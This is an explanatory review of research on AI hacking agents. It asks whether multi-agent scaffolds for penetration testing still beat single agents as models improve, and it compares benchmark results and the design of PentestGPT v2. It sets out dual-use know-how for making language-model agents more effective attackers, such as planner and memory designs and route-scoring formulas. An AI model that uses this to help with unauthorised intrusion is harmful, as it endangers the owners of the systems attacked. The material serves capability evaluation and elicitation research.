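# Does the advantage of multi-agent hacking scaffolds shrink as AI models improve?

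## What multi-agent hacking scaffolds are and why they were built

A language model only produces text. To attack a test computer, it needs other software to run that text as commands, return the results and ask for the next step. That software is the scaffold (many papers say "harness"), and it gives the model its tools, prompts, memory and control loop. The base model is the language model without the scaffold. Since 2023, security researchers have built scaffolds for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) counts 81 papers on the subject up to June 2026.

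Some of these scaffolds run a single agent, meaning one model instance that keeps the whole record of a task and chooses every action. A multi-agent scaffold splits a task among several model instances, usually a planner that divides the work and sub-agents that carry out the parts.

The choice of scaffold matters outside engineering because AI companies and government institutes use hacking tests to judge how dangerous a model's hacking ability is. Trying to get a model's best performance in a test is called elicitation, and the choice of scaffold is part of it. If a model performs better as a team of agents, an assessor who tests it only as a single agent will underestimate its ability.

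### The same task with one agent and with a team

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, a set of hacking tasks for language models, write the loop of a single agent in three lines:

rₜ, aₜ = Act(mₜ)
sₜ, oₜ = Execute(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)
mₜ₊₁ = Update(mₜ, rₜ, oₜ)

At step t, the model reads its memory m and writes a response r, which contains an action a, usually a command. The scaffold runs the action, which changes the state s of the test environment and produces an observation o, usually the command's output. The scaffold then forms the next memory from the old memory, the response and the observation. The loop ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps.

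Most of the argument about teams concerns the third line. The model can use only what the memory contains. The context window (the maximum length of text a model can take in at once) limits how much the memory can hold, so designers often trim it. Zhang and colleagues' agent saw only its initial instructions and its last three responses and observations.

In an abstract example, a test machine offers three services, A, B and C. The goal is to find the flag, a hidden string that proves success. A is a dead end. B has a weakness that yields a password, and the password opens C, which holds the flag.

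A single agent lists the three services and starts with A. After forty commands it has found nothing, and its memory has filled with the commands and their output. It then tries B and finds the password. To use it, the agent needs to recall from its first step that C exists and requires a password. If that information is still in its memory and the model picks it out, the agent finishes. No information can be lost between agents, because one agent does all the work.

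With a planner and sub-agents, the planner lists A, B and C and starts a sub-agent on A with an empty memory and one instruction. The sub-agent runs its forty commands and reports in one sentence that it found no way in. A second sub-agent tries B and returns the password. A third tries C with the password in its instructions. The planner's memory now holds three short reports instead of the output of every command, but the planner relies on those reports being complete. If the second sub-agent had left the password out of its report, the planner would have had no reason to start a sub-agent on C.

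In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, a review and test of such scaffolds, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) count this loss of information between agents among the main drawbacks of team designs. Some scaffolds counter it with a shared record (a "blackboard" in some papers), where agents write and read findings. A scaffold's orchestration is the set of rules by which it assigns work and passes on results. A designer can fix the order of the agents in advance, which makes runs more predictable but lets an early error carry through to later agents. Alternatively, one agent can choose which agent runs next as results come in, which adapts better but depends heavily on that agent's view of the whole task.

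Several agents can also make independent parallel attempts at the same task. They don't communicate, and the task counts as solved if any one of them succeeds.

Researchers don't agree on what counts as a separate agent. Peng and colleagues define an agent as a model with an assigned role, its own context window and authority to make decisions. They adopted this definition because researchers label systems inconsistently. For example, the second version of PentestGPT is called a single-agent system even though it includes a summariser, which counts as a separate agent in other scaffolds. Any comparison of single-agent and multi-agent scaffolds therefore has to state what its single agent included.

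### How the team designs arose

He et al. divide the field's history into four phases. In 2023, models could only advise, and a person typed the commands. Single agents with direct access to tools came next, but long tasks overfilled their context windows. The multi-agent designs of 2024 and 2025 spread that context over several model instances. Since 2025, researchers have also trained models by reinforcement learning on hacking tasks with checkable results, which changes the model itself rather than only the software around it.

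*PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which belongs to the first phase, began with a study of how models fail. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard directed attacks on 13 practice machines, while a human expert carried out each instruction as given and reported the result. Loss of session context caused the most failures, with 74 cases, compared with 55 for false commands. The models also focused on the most recent task in the conversation and seldom returned to earlier findings.

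Deng and colleagues responded by splitting the work among three modules, each with its own model session. A reasoning module keeps a task tree, an outline of what is done, open or failed, and picks the next task from it. A generation module opens a fresh session for that task and turns it into exact commands. A parsing module condenses tool output before the other modules read it. With GPT-4, the system solved six of seven easy machines and two of four medium ones, while GPT-4 alone solved four easy machines and one medium one. Every version struggled on the two hard machines because, according to Deng and colleagues, the structure added no knowledge of vulnerabilities. A human still ran the commands, and He and colleagues do not mark PentestGPT as a multi-agent system, but most later agent teams also separate the overview from the detailed work.

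Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024), in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, built a three-layer team of agents that works without a human. A planner explores a website and decides which kinds of vulnerability to try on which pages. A team manager chooses which of six expert agents to run, reads the results of earlier runs and reruns experts with narrower instructions. Four experts each cover one class of web vulnerability, a fifth uses a scanning tool and the sixth is a generalist.

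The test set held 14 real vulnerabilities in open-source web software, all published after the training cutoff of the main model, an early-2024 version of GPT-4. The word "zero-day" in the title usually means that a vulnerability is publicly unknown, as *AutoPentest* (2025), a paper on a later multi-agent system, points out. These 14, however, had public entries, which the researchers kept the agents from looking up.

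The team exploited 42% of the vulnerabilities when allowed five attempts at each, and 18% of its individual attempts succeeded. Those figures are 2.0 and 4.3 times what a single GPT-4 agent achieved without a description of the vulnerability. The paper gives the single agent's percentages only in a chart, but they work out to about 21% and 4%. The set is small, so the gap at five attempts is roughly six vulnerabilities against three. A single agent that did receive the description outperformed the team by a factor of 1.8. The same team exploited none of the vulnerabilities when it ran on two open models of the time, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Both tended to repeat one wrong approach, and Llama often refused the task.

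*D-CIPHER* (Udeshi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to hacking puzzles. An "auto-prompter" first looks over the challenge and writes the opening instructions. The planner then assigns tasks one at a time, each to a new executor that starts with an empty history and returns only a summary. The full system solved 19.0% of 200 challenges with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 10.5% with GPT-4o. Without the planner, a single executor doing all the work solved 14.0% and 9.0%, respectively.

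This comparison is cleaner than most because the model, tasks and tools stayed the same. However, the single agent could not see its full history. Under the paper's settings, an executor sees only its last five actions and outputs in full, along with its own earlier reasoning. That limit suits a sub-agent with a small task but handicaps an agent that must solve the entire challenge, so the differences of 5.0 and 1.5 points may overstate how much the planner helped.

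### The weakness behind each component

Later scaffolds mix and rename these parts, but five functions recur. Each answered a particular failing of the models of 2023 and 2024.

| Component | What it does | Weakness behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Summariser | Shortens tool output and old history | A single tool could return thousands of tokens (word fragments) and crowd out earlier findings |
| Role division | Gives each part of the task its own instance, memory and instructions | In one long record models lost focus and invented details |
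| Retrieved tool documentation | Adds texts on tools and vulnerabilities to the prompt | Models misconfigured tools, made up tools that do not exist, and lacked recent knowledge |
| Planner | Keeps the overall state and picks the next part | Models fixed on the latest task and got confused when they had to back out of a dead end |
| Checker | Compares results or plan updates with what should have happened, and returns errors | Models wrote false statements into their notes, and later steps built on them |

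Parts of a scaffold can be simple. PentestGPT, for example, has a checker that verifies after every update that only the lowest entries of the task tree have changed, because the result of one command should not change the whole plan. If more has changed, the model must produce the update again.

Researchers can roughly estimate what each component of a scaffold contributes by removing one at a time, which is called ablation. When Deng and colleagues removed the parsing module in 2023, performance fell only slightly, because their version of GPT-4 had a 32,000-token window that already held most tool outputs. The longer window had already removed much of the need for that module. Without the reasoning module, the system completed just 53.6% of the sub-tasks that the full version completed, fewer than GPT-4 did with no scaffold of this kind.

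Zhu and colleagues found something similar. When they dispatched the experts at random, without the planning hierarchy, success per attempt fell by a factor of 13. Replacing the experts with one general agent reduced it by a factor of 2.1, as did removing the handful of documents that each expert could consult. A single agent can read documents too, so part of the team's lead may have come from the documents rather than from teamwork.

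Every entry in the right-hand column describes a weakness of a base model. If a newer model no longer has that weakness, the component built to address it becomes less useful. Peng and colleagues think this has already happened to a considerable degree with the shortage of context. This is the main reason to expect the advantage of teams to shrink, but it does not apply to everything a team does. For instance, several agents can work on different parts at the same time, and a better model does not remove that benefit.

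### The kinds of test

Capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) are self-contained hacking puzzles, which an agent solves by finding the flag. Three sets of them recur in the literature. NYU CTF Bench, which D-CIPHER used, has 200 challenges from a university-level competition. Cybench has 40 from professional-level competitions, which Zhang and colleagues grade by how long the first human team took to solve them, from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The XBOW set, published by the security company of the same name, contains web challenges. Peng and colleagues took their tasks from it to reduce the risk that the answers were in the models' training data.

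He and colleagues ran the same agent on a fixed CTF set and in live competitions, and identified 71 cases in which it had recalled a flag from training data. Average success dropped by 29% once they excluded these cases. Recalled flags bias comparisons of scaffolds, because an agent that remembers the flag doesn't need a planner, so designs with and without one will look more alike than they are.

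A second kind of test uses whole computers with deliberate weaknesses, which training platforms such as HackTheBox and VulnHub provide. The tester has to get from a first scan to full control. The PentestGPT study divided the work on its 13 machines into 182 sub-tasks, about 14 per machine, so the tester has more to keep track of than in most puzzles.

Networks are the third kind. GOAD ("Game of Active Directory") is a free practice network of Windows machines with the account system that many companies use. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which researchers test a multi-step attack. What an agent finds on one machine may become useful only much later, on another, so keeping a single long record should work worst on networks. Evidence from cyber ranges can test whether this is true of current models.

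### The question in exact form

Let S(M) be the share of a fixed set of tasks that a scaffold solves with base model M. The multi-agent advantage is then

A(M) = S_team(M) − S_single(M).

The advantage here is a difference in percentage points, and the choice of measure affects whether it appears to shrink. In Zhu and colleagues' results, the team's lead as a ratio falls from 4.3 to 2.0 when both sides get five attempts, but its lead in percentage points rises from about 14 to about 21.

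The single agent in the formula may be a purpose-built hacking agent or a general-purpose coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, that was not built for hacking. The multi-agent scaffold and the single agent may also spend different amounts. In the D-CIPHER tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a solved challenge cost $0.52 on average with the planner and $0.36 without it. Only an equal-budget comparison, in which both sides may use the same amount of tokens, money or time, separates the effect of the structure from the effect of the budget.

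In the early results, the multi-agent advantage did not fall steadily as models improved. Zhu and colleagues' team of agents had no success with the weaker open models but a clear lead with GPT-4, and D-CIPHER's planner added more to Claude 3.5 Sonnet than to GPT-4o, which was weaker on those challenges. Apparently, a model had to reach a certain level before it could use a team at all. All of these models are now several generations old, and the dispute is over how large the advantage is above that level, with the model and tasks held fixed, and whether it falls as the model gets stronger.

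## The case that stronger models make orchestration unnecessary

Some researchers expect the multi-agent advantage to fall towards zero as models improve. Summarisers, separate roles and tool documentation all make up for weaknesses that are less severe in newer models. For example, a model that can read a million tokens at once doesn't need a summariser to get through a long scan report. Handing work from one agent to another, however, can lose information whichever model does it, so these researchers think a team might eventually do worse than a single agent.

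Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a developer guide from the maker of the Claude models, makes the same point about scaffolds in general. A scaffold contains assumptions about what the model cannot do alone, and these "grow stale" as the model improves.

The argument is easier to test if one splits the multi-agent advantage in two. Tasks that both sides solve, or that both fail, cancel out of the difference, which leaves

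A(M) = T(M) − L(M),

where T(M) is the share of tasks that only the team solves with model M, and L(M) is the share that only the single agent solves. If the argument is right, T falls as models improve and L does not. Once T is smaller than L, the team does worse than the single agent.

### Evidence from outside hacking

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, compared single agents with multi-agent teams on 15 data sets from fields such as programming, mathematics and travel planning. For three of the data sets, they compared results that the teams' developers had published using ChatGPT with their own runs using a stronger model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the team's lead over the single agent fell from 20.7 points (87.7% against 67.0%) to 3.0 points (93.2% against 90.2%). The lead fell from 16.0 points to 1.2 on a second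 programming set, and from 8 to 0.8 on a set of school mathematics problems.

Part of this fall occurs because a single agent that already solves 90% of the tasks leaves a team little to add. But the teams' gain also shrank as a share of the tasks the single agent missed, from 63% with ChatGPT to 31% with Gemini on HumanEval. A more serious problem is that the older figures come from the developers of the multi-agent systems, who may have tuned them to ChatGPT.

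Gao and colleagues also compared the two designs task by task, which comes close to measuring T and L directly. The designs tied on about 80% of the tasks. With Gemini 2.0 Flash in place of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the number of tasks both designs solved rose, but the numbers solved only by the team and only by the single agent stayed roughly the same, so the team's advantage can't have changed much. This was probably a smaller step in ability than the one from ChatGPT, so the two findings don't contradict each other, but the second doesn't show the fall in T that the argument depends on. On AIME, the hardest mathematics set in the study, the teams kept a consistent lead.

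Gao and colleagues give more direct evidence of the drawbacks of using several agents. In one mathematics problem, three agents proposed answers and a summariser reported to the next round. One agent found the correct answer, 55, but the summariser wrote only that the three results were inconsistent, and in the next round the same agent answered 28. A single agent would still have had the earlier solution in its record. In some programming tasks the problem was too much information, and the agents that analysed and tested the code raised so many unlikely cases that the agent writing it failed. The teams were also expensive, reading between 4 and 220 times as many input tokens as the single agent on all but one of the data sets with reported token counts.

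How much these drawbacks matter depends on the task. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed: teams tend to do better on work that splits into parallel parts, but can do worse where each step depends closely on the last. Much of hacking involves such dependent steps, since an agent often needs a password it found on one service to get into the next.

Dividing work into roles doesn't strictly require several agents, either. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) describes how to turn a team's roles into "skills" that one agent selects as needed. On three benchmarks of reasoning and programming, these single agents were about as accurate as the teams, and on average they used 54% fewer tokens and took half as long.

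The argument's weakest step is probably its claim that the loss from handing over work stays the same. A stronger model should also write more complete reports and notice sooner when one is missing something. L could therefore fall along with T, and the advantage could settle at a small positive value instead of turning negative.

### Five hacking systems on four models

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from the group that built PentestGPT, is the broadest test of this argument in hacking. It compares five published systems, each run with four models: GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. The tasks were the 104 web challenges of the XBOW set, the 13 practice machines from the first PentestGPT study, and a GOAD network with five hosts. Each system had three trials, and the best one counted. The table gives the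 percentage of XBOW challenges solved.

| System | Design | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | Modules that advise a human operator | 27 | 36 | 39 | 42 |
| AutoPT | Single agent | 28 | 35 | 37 | 40 |
| PentestAgent | Team with retrieved documentation | 34 | 42 | 46 | 49 |
| VulnBot | Team that works in three phases | 39 | 44 | 46 | 45 |
| Cochise | Team built for Windows company networks | 34 | 39 | 39 | 43 |

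The scores ranged from 27% to 39% with GPT-4o and from 40% to 49% with GPT-5. Deng and colleagues divide the gap between the highest and lowest scores by the lowest, which gives a relative spread of 44% for GPT-4o and 22.5% for GPT-5. They interpret this as convergence, meaning that the choice of system matters less as models improve.

Deng and colleagues explain this by distinguishing transient from persistent challenges. Transient challenges shrink as models improve, and include short context windows, poor instruction-following, unreliable tool use and gaps in security knowledge. Persistent challenges come from the structure of an attack. The attacker has to plan over ten or more steps, decide when to stop exploring and commit to a path, store findings outside a memory that degrades, and judge how hard a path will be. Deng and colleagues count role division, summaries and retrieved documentation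 as fixes for transient challenges. Their own new system, PentestGPT v2, still adds structure, in the form of planning and memory, to address the persistent challenges, but it is a single agent.

The convergence is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. The range narrowed only from 12 points to 9. It also covers all five systems, whereas the multi-agent advantage is the gap between teams and single agents. AutoPT trailed the best team by 11 points with GPT-4o and still trailed by 9 with GPT-5. Deng and colleagues report that the range on the practice machines went from 4–6 machines to 7–8, but the 7–8 range leaves out Cochise, which stayed at four with every model. No system compromised more than two of the five GOAD hosts.

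A later experiment in the same paper supports the view better. To measure what the parts of PentestGPT v2 contribute, Deng and colleagues first ran an agent with almost no scaffold, just a command line, a simple prompt and a memory that kept only recent entries. With GPT-5.2 in its extended reasoning mode, this agent solved 54% of the XBOW web challenges, 8 of the 13 machines and 2 of the hosts in the GOAD network. With the same model, VulnBot solved 56% of the challenges, 9 machines and 2 hosts, and PentestAgent solved 61%, 9 and 2. The two multi-agent systems therefore beat the bare agent by 2 and 7 percentage points on the web challenges and by one machine each, but compromised no more hosts. Both ran at their default settings, and their developers might have got better results. But the bare agent was also limited, because it lost its early findings on long tasks.

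Documentation, one of the supposed benefits of team scaffolds, also helps without a team. When Deng and colleagues gave PentestGPT the tool instructions it had lacked, its XBOW score rose from 27% to 38%, close to the 39% scored by VulnBot, the best team scaffold with GPT-4o.

Their results on context are less favourable to the view. They write that limited context windows largely stop being a problem with models that can read a million tokens, but they also measured how well models use a full window. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50 tasks with one clear answer each, and padded the prompts with real tool output from earlier attacks. Accuracy held up until the text filled about 40% of the window. It then fell from 94% to 78% at 60% full, and to 61% at 80% full. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may cope better. Still, a window ten times as long may not give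 an agent ten times as much usable memory, so splitting up a long record could remain useful for longer than the advertised sizes imply.

### Three structures on the same challenges

The systems in that comparison differ in their tools and prompts as well as in the number of agents. Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, removed most of those differences by building the single agent and the teams from the same parts. They chose 30 XBOW challenges from 14 vulnerability classes and solved them all by hand first so they could see where an agent went wrong.

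Bouchari and colleagues' first structure is a single agent, the executor, which explores the target, makes a plan and carries it out. The second adds an evaluator, which scores each action before it runs and can send it back up to three times. The third adds a planner, which scouts the target first and gives the other two agents a plan. Each structure had three runs per challenge, with at most 50 steps per run. For comparison, the researchers also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, with Opus 4.5.

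| Model and structure | Challenges solved at least once | Successful runs | Average steps | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, executor | 9 of 30 | not given | 36.7 | $1.43 | 162 s |
| GPT-5, executor | 19 of 30 | 45 of 90 | 31.6 | $0.90 | 337 s |
| GPT-5, executor and evaluator | 19 of 30 | 50 of 90 | 28.8 | $0.64 | 799 s |
| GPT-5, planner, executor and evaluator | 19 of 30 | 53 of 90 | 24.1 | $0.59 | 926 s |
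| Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 45.5 | $1.26 | 285 s |

With a better model, the single agent solved more than twice as many challenges when given a few tries at each. Adding other agents to GPT-5 did not raise that number.

Orchestration still helps someone who gets only one try. The full team succeeded in 59% of its runs, compared with 50% for the executor alone, and solved 16 challenges in all three runs, compared with 12. The team also cost about a third less per challenge, although it took almost three times as long. Much of the saving came from failed runs. An executor on the wrong track tended to try one plausible idea after another until it ran out of steps, while the team usually gave up at around step 40. The step counts slightly understate the teams' work because they leave out the evaluator's calls. Bouchari and colleagues conclude that structure makes agents more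 reliable and cheaper but doesn't enable them to solve more challenges.

This experiment can't show that the advantage has shrunk, because it didn't test GPT-4.1 in a team. Adding a planner and an evaluator might have raised that model's total of nine solved challenges by six, or not at all. Only a gain of six would have fitted the claim that weaker models gain more from a team.

The comparison with Claude Code is looser still, since both the model and the software differ. The tie at 19 also compares the engineered team's best of three runs with a single Claude Code run, because usage limits kept Bouchari and colleagues from repeating the Claude Code tests. Claude Code solved 63% of the challenges in its one run, while the best engineered team averaged 59% per run. On 30 challenges, that gap is little more than one challenge, so one can claim only that they performed about equally. But Claude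 Code did this without being built for hacking and without a designed division of labour. It could have started its own sub-agents but rarely did, relying almost entirely on reading files and running commands.

All the GPT-5 teams and Claude Code may have performed similarly partly because they faced the same obstacles. The full team and Claude Code failed on the same kinds of challenge, including some that required a web browser, which neither had. One challenge required several actions at almost the same time. The full team could not do this, and Claude Code did not recognise that it was necessary. If every design lacks a tool that a challenge requires, the number solved doesn't show which design is better.

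In a larger comparison, Peng and colleagues found that three single agents ranked in the top six among the frameworks tested. On easy challenges, most single agents did about as well as the best teams.

### Plain agents from 2024 to 2026

The suspicion that simple agents are enough predates all of these models. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) tested it for Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, using InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level puzzles. Google DeepMind had reported 29% on part of this set, and the best published result was 72%, from EnIGMA, a single agent with specially built interactive tools that its developers credited for the score.

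The Palisade agent wrote a short thought before each command and made one plan, before its twelfth turn. GPT-4o did everything except the plan, which the stronger o1-preview wrote. Within five attempts per puzzle, the agent solved 81 of 85 (95%). Turtayev and colleagues had left out 15 puzzles, most of which depended on internet resources that were no longer available, so this percentage is hard to compare with EnIGMA's. But even if all 72 of EnIGMA's successes were among the 85 remaining puzzles, it would have solved only 85% of them, so the plain agent led by at least ten points.

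Turtayev and colleagues then changed one thing at a time. Without the plan, the agent still solved 78 puzzles. With the smaller GPT-4o mini doing the work, it solved 71. So the model mattered more than the planning step, at least on puzzles this easy. Repeated attempts also helped. An early version with GPT-4o solved 26 puzzles in one attempt and 43 in ten. Some answers may have come from training data. When the researchers told an agent to submit flags without solving the puzzles, it got nine right, though seven were very simple.

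This result showed that earlier evaluators had got too little performance out of ordinary agents. It is often relevant to arguments about multi-agent teams, but it didn't test a team. The "plain" agent also got its plan from a second model, which is similar to having a planner.

Turtayev and colleagues declared the puzzle set saturated and asked for harder ones, but researchers have kept using it for other purposes. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) applies it to small models that run on local machines, where dividing up the context is still an open question. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) uses it as one of four sets to test six large models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in scaffolds with default settings. That study examines how agents obtain their flags, because a solved puzzle alone is no longer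 much evidence of what a strong model can do.

*Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) has since tested a plain agent on harder tasks. It ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex, without any hacking-specific additions, on all 104 XBOW challenges, with a new random flag planted for each run so that Codex could not succeed by recalling a memorised one. Averaged over two passes, Codex solved 67.3% of the challenges with GPT-5, 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5. The spending limit per challenge also rose with the model, from $0.75 to $5.00, but that explains only part of the gain. GPT-5.5 solved 89 challenges for no more than $0.75 each, while GPT-5 solved 81 across both passes combined.

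These figures are far above those of the older multi-agent teams. With GPT-5, the five systems that Deng and colleagues tested solved between 40% and 49% of the same set, even counting the best of three trials. The studies are not strictly comparable, and Dhakal and colleagues had to repair about 40 of the targets to make them run, but repairs alone can't easily explain a gap of nearly 20 points. At the least, a team that beats the single agents in its own study may not beat a good general-purpose agent.

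Dhakal and colleagues also tried adding detailed security instructions to Codex. With GPT-5, it solved 70 challenges in each of two passes without the instructions, 64 and 58 with one set, and 60 and 68 with another. Single passes are noisy, as 22 challenges changed between solved and unsolved across the two default passes, but there is no sign that the model needed the advice. That fits the claim that models now have the security knowledge scaffolds used to supply.

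Specialised systems kept a lead in two comparisons where both systems used the same model. MAPTA, a team with a coordinator and separate agents for attacking and checking, had reported 76.9% with GPT-5, 9.6 points above Codex. PentestGPT v2 had reported 85% with GPT-5.2, a lead of 5.2 points. The smaller second lead doesn't show that the advantage of teams shrank, because it belongs to a different system that is not a team. The published scores also come from other laboratories' runs.

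MAPTA's lead depends heavily on which single agent it is compared with. Two other coding agents, OpenCode and Pi, averaged 53% and 50% with GPT-5. If Dhakal and colleagues had compared MAPTA only with Pi, its lead would have been 27 points instead of 9.6.

The GPT-5.5 result is the best evidence for this view so far, though it involves no team. A newer model with a good coding agent exceeded the limit of 19 in 30, which Bouchari and colleagues took as a sign of fundamental weaknesses in how language models reason about security. Since Codex alone now solves 92.3% of the XBOW set, a team with the same model could add at most 7.7 points there. The XBOW set is now too easy to show whether teams could solve more of the tasks that Codex with GPT-5.5 still fails.

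## The case that structure still helps strong models

Deng and colleagues call some challenges persistent, such as planning a long attack and knowing when to give up on a route. These challenges come from the task itself, and human experts face them too, so a better model may still struggle with them. A scaffold that helps with them could stay useful after summarisers and tool documentation no longer are.

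The argument also depends on which tasks assessors choose. Once models solve nearly all of a test set, as Codex with GPT-5.5 does on XBOW, assessors tend to move to a harder one. Suppose an attack needs n steps in a row and a model gets each step right with probability p. The whole attack then succeeds with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.9, the model completes 73% of three-step attacks but only 35% of ten-step attacks. A better model with p = 0.97 completes 74% of ten-step attacks but only 34% of 35-step attacks, about the same rate as the weaker model on ten steps.

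This calculation assumes that an agent can't recover from a mistake. A real agent can recover if it notices that a route has failed, remembers the alternatives and still has the findings it needs. A scaffold can help with all three, and it has more chances to do so on longer tasks.

The argument is compatible with a shrinking multi-agent advantage. A(M) compares models on a fixed set of tasks, so it can fall on every set as models improve, yet remain as large as before on whichever set is hard for current models.

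### Failures of tools and failures of planning

The best evidence that structure still helps strong models comes from the 2026 study by Deng and colleagues, although its comparison of five systems supports the opposite view. They read the logs of 200 failed attempts, 40 from each system. Two researchers sorted the failures independently and then settled their disagreements.

In 42% of the failures, the agent had the right idea but could not carry it out, because it lacked a tool, got a command wrong or misread the output. Deng and colleagues call these Type A failures, and "tool failures" is a plainer name. In the other 58%, which they call Type B, the agent had adequate tools and had used them successfully earlier in the session, but it lost its way. These planning failures took four forms:

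| Planning failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Forgetting an earlier finding, such as a password | 18% |
| Committing to one route too early | 16% |
| Misjudging when to stop exploring and act | 12% |
| Completing separate stages but failing to link them | 12% |

The mix of failures changed with the length of the task. On XBOW, a set of web challenges that typically take one to three steps to solve, 68% of failures were tool failures. On GOAD, a Windows network where an attack takes five to ten steps across several machines, 79% were planning failures. This fits the argument from harder tasks, although the two sets differ in type as well as length.

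Deng and colleagues go further and claim that planning failures have largely the same cause whichever model the agent uses. They do not break the 200 failures down by model, so their failure analysis can't confirm this, and some of their other results suggest that better models help. VulnBot, one of the older team scaffolds, compromised no GOAD hosts with GPT-4o, one with GPT-5 and two with GPT-5.2 in its extended reasoning mode. The numbers are tiny, but the scaffold stayed the same while the results on the longest tasks improved.

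The proposed cause is that agents cannot judge how hard a route is while following it. An agent that doesn't know whether a route needs 3 steps or 30 has no good basis for deciding when to leave it.

### How PentestGPT v2 chooses what to try

PentestGPT v2 has a tool layer to prevent tool failures. It also has a difficulty estimate, a tree search and an external memory to prevent planning failures.

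The tool layer covers 38 security tools. For each one, it specifies the inputs the model must supply, checks them before running the tool, and converts the output into a fixed format. It also has ready-made sequences of tool calls, with fallbacks, and retrieves documentation when the agent meets something unfamiliar. Deng and colleagues excluded published solutions to the test machines from this documentation.

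The difficulty estimate gives each route a score D:

D = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2L + 0.2(1 − S)

- H is the number of steps that the model thinks remain, rescaled so that the longest active route gets 1 and the shortest gets 0. In a trial on 50 logs, the model's guesses were wrong by 4.2 steps on average but put routes in roughly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.71). The formula therefore uses only the relative values.
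- E is the average strength of the evidence along the route. A working password counts as 1.0, a confirmed weakness as 0.8, a plausible guess as 0.5 and speculation as 0.3.
- L is the fraction of the context window already in use.
- S is the success rate of earlier attempts on the route, with a correction for small numbers.

The agent gathers more information if D is above 0.6 and attacks if it is below 0.3. Between 0.3 and 0.6, the model receives the scores and chooses what to do. The scaffold drops a route that still scores above 0.8 after three attempts.

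In the abstract machine with three services, A is a dead end and B yields the password for C. Suppose the context window is 60% full. After repeated failures on A, the agent might have H = 1, E = 0.3 and S = 0.1, which gives D = 0.81, so the scaffold drops the route. On B, with a confirmed weakness, it might have H = 0, E = 0.8 and S = 0.6, which gives D = 0.26, so the agent attacks.

The tree search decides which route to examine next. Its tree holds facts, untested ideas and actions already taken, and it picks the branch with the highest value of

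P + √2 · √(ln N / n) − 0.5D

P is the branch's promise, a number from 0 to 1. N is the number of actions so far, and n is the number taken on this branch. The middle term is large for branches the agent has hardly tried, so the agent does not neglect them. After each action, the scaffold replaces P with 0.7P + 0.3r, where r is 1 for success, 0.5 for partial success and 0.1 for failure. A branch that starts at 0.8 falls to 0.59 after one failure and to 0.34 after three.

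The external memory is a database of hosts, services, passwords, open sessions and vulnerabilities. When the agent works on a branch, the scaffold gives the model the steps that led there, the facts about that target and short summaries of the other branches. When the context window is nearly 40% full, the scaffold starts compressing the less relevant material. It sends each new password to every idea in the tree that might need it and reconsiders dropped branches that the password could reopen. In the example, the password from B would therefore reach C even if the model had forgotten about C.

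PentestGPT v2 does all this with a single agent, so its success is evidence for structured search and memory, not for dividing work among agents. Still, its branch summaries do the job of a sub-agent's report, and showing the model only what concerns the current branch is much like starting a sub-agent with an empty memory. The framework that the PentestGPT project now maintains is closer to a team. A newly started supervisor chooses one task, a newly started executor carries it out, and a database keeps the state between them.

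### Results with three models

Deng and colleagues ran PentestGPT v2 and four of the older systems with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each with and without extended reasoning. The table compares PentestGPT v2 with the best older system for the same model and test.

| Model | XBOW, v2 against best older system | Lead in points | Machines (of 13) | GOAD hosts (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
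| GPT-5.2 | 76% against 52% | 24 | 11 against 8 | 3 against 2 |
| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 85% against 61% | 24 | 12 against 9 | 4 against 2 |
| Opus 4.5 | 81% against 54% | 27 | 10 against 8 | 3 against 2 |
| Opus 4.5, extended reasoning | 91% against 60% | 31 | 12 against 9 | 4 against 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% against 46% | 30 | 10 against 7 | 3 against 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, extended reasoning | 79% against 54% | 25 | 11 against 8 | 3 against 2 |

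The paper's headline comparison is 91% against 61%, but the 61% comes from GPT-5.2. With Opus 4.5, the best older system reached 60%. The 91% is the best of three trials, which averaged 89%.

The lead shows no clear trend with stronger settings. Extended reasoning left it unchanged for GPT-5.2, raised it by four points for Opus 4.5 and lowered it by five for Gemini 3 Pro, while scores on XBOW varied by two or three points between trials. The three models also cover a narrow range of ability because they belong to the same generation. Deng and colleagues did not run the full system on the three test sets with GPT-4o, so their results don't show whether the lead was larger with an older model.

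The older systems ran the same models as PentestGPT v2 but without its tools. They kept their original ways of calling tools and their default settings, so its leads reflect both better tools and better planning. Deng and colleagues report no common spending limit, but extra model calls can't explain much of the difference. PentestGPT v2 made 23% fewer calls per task than the older systems' average on XBOW and 18% more on GOAD, where a full run took about three hours and cost $28.50.

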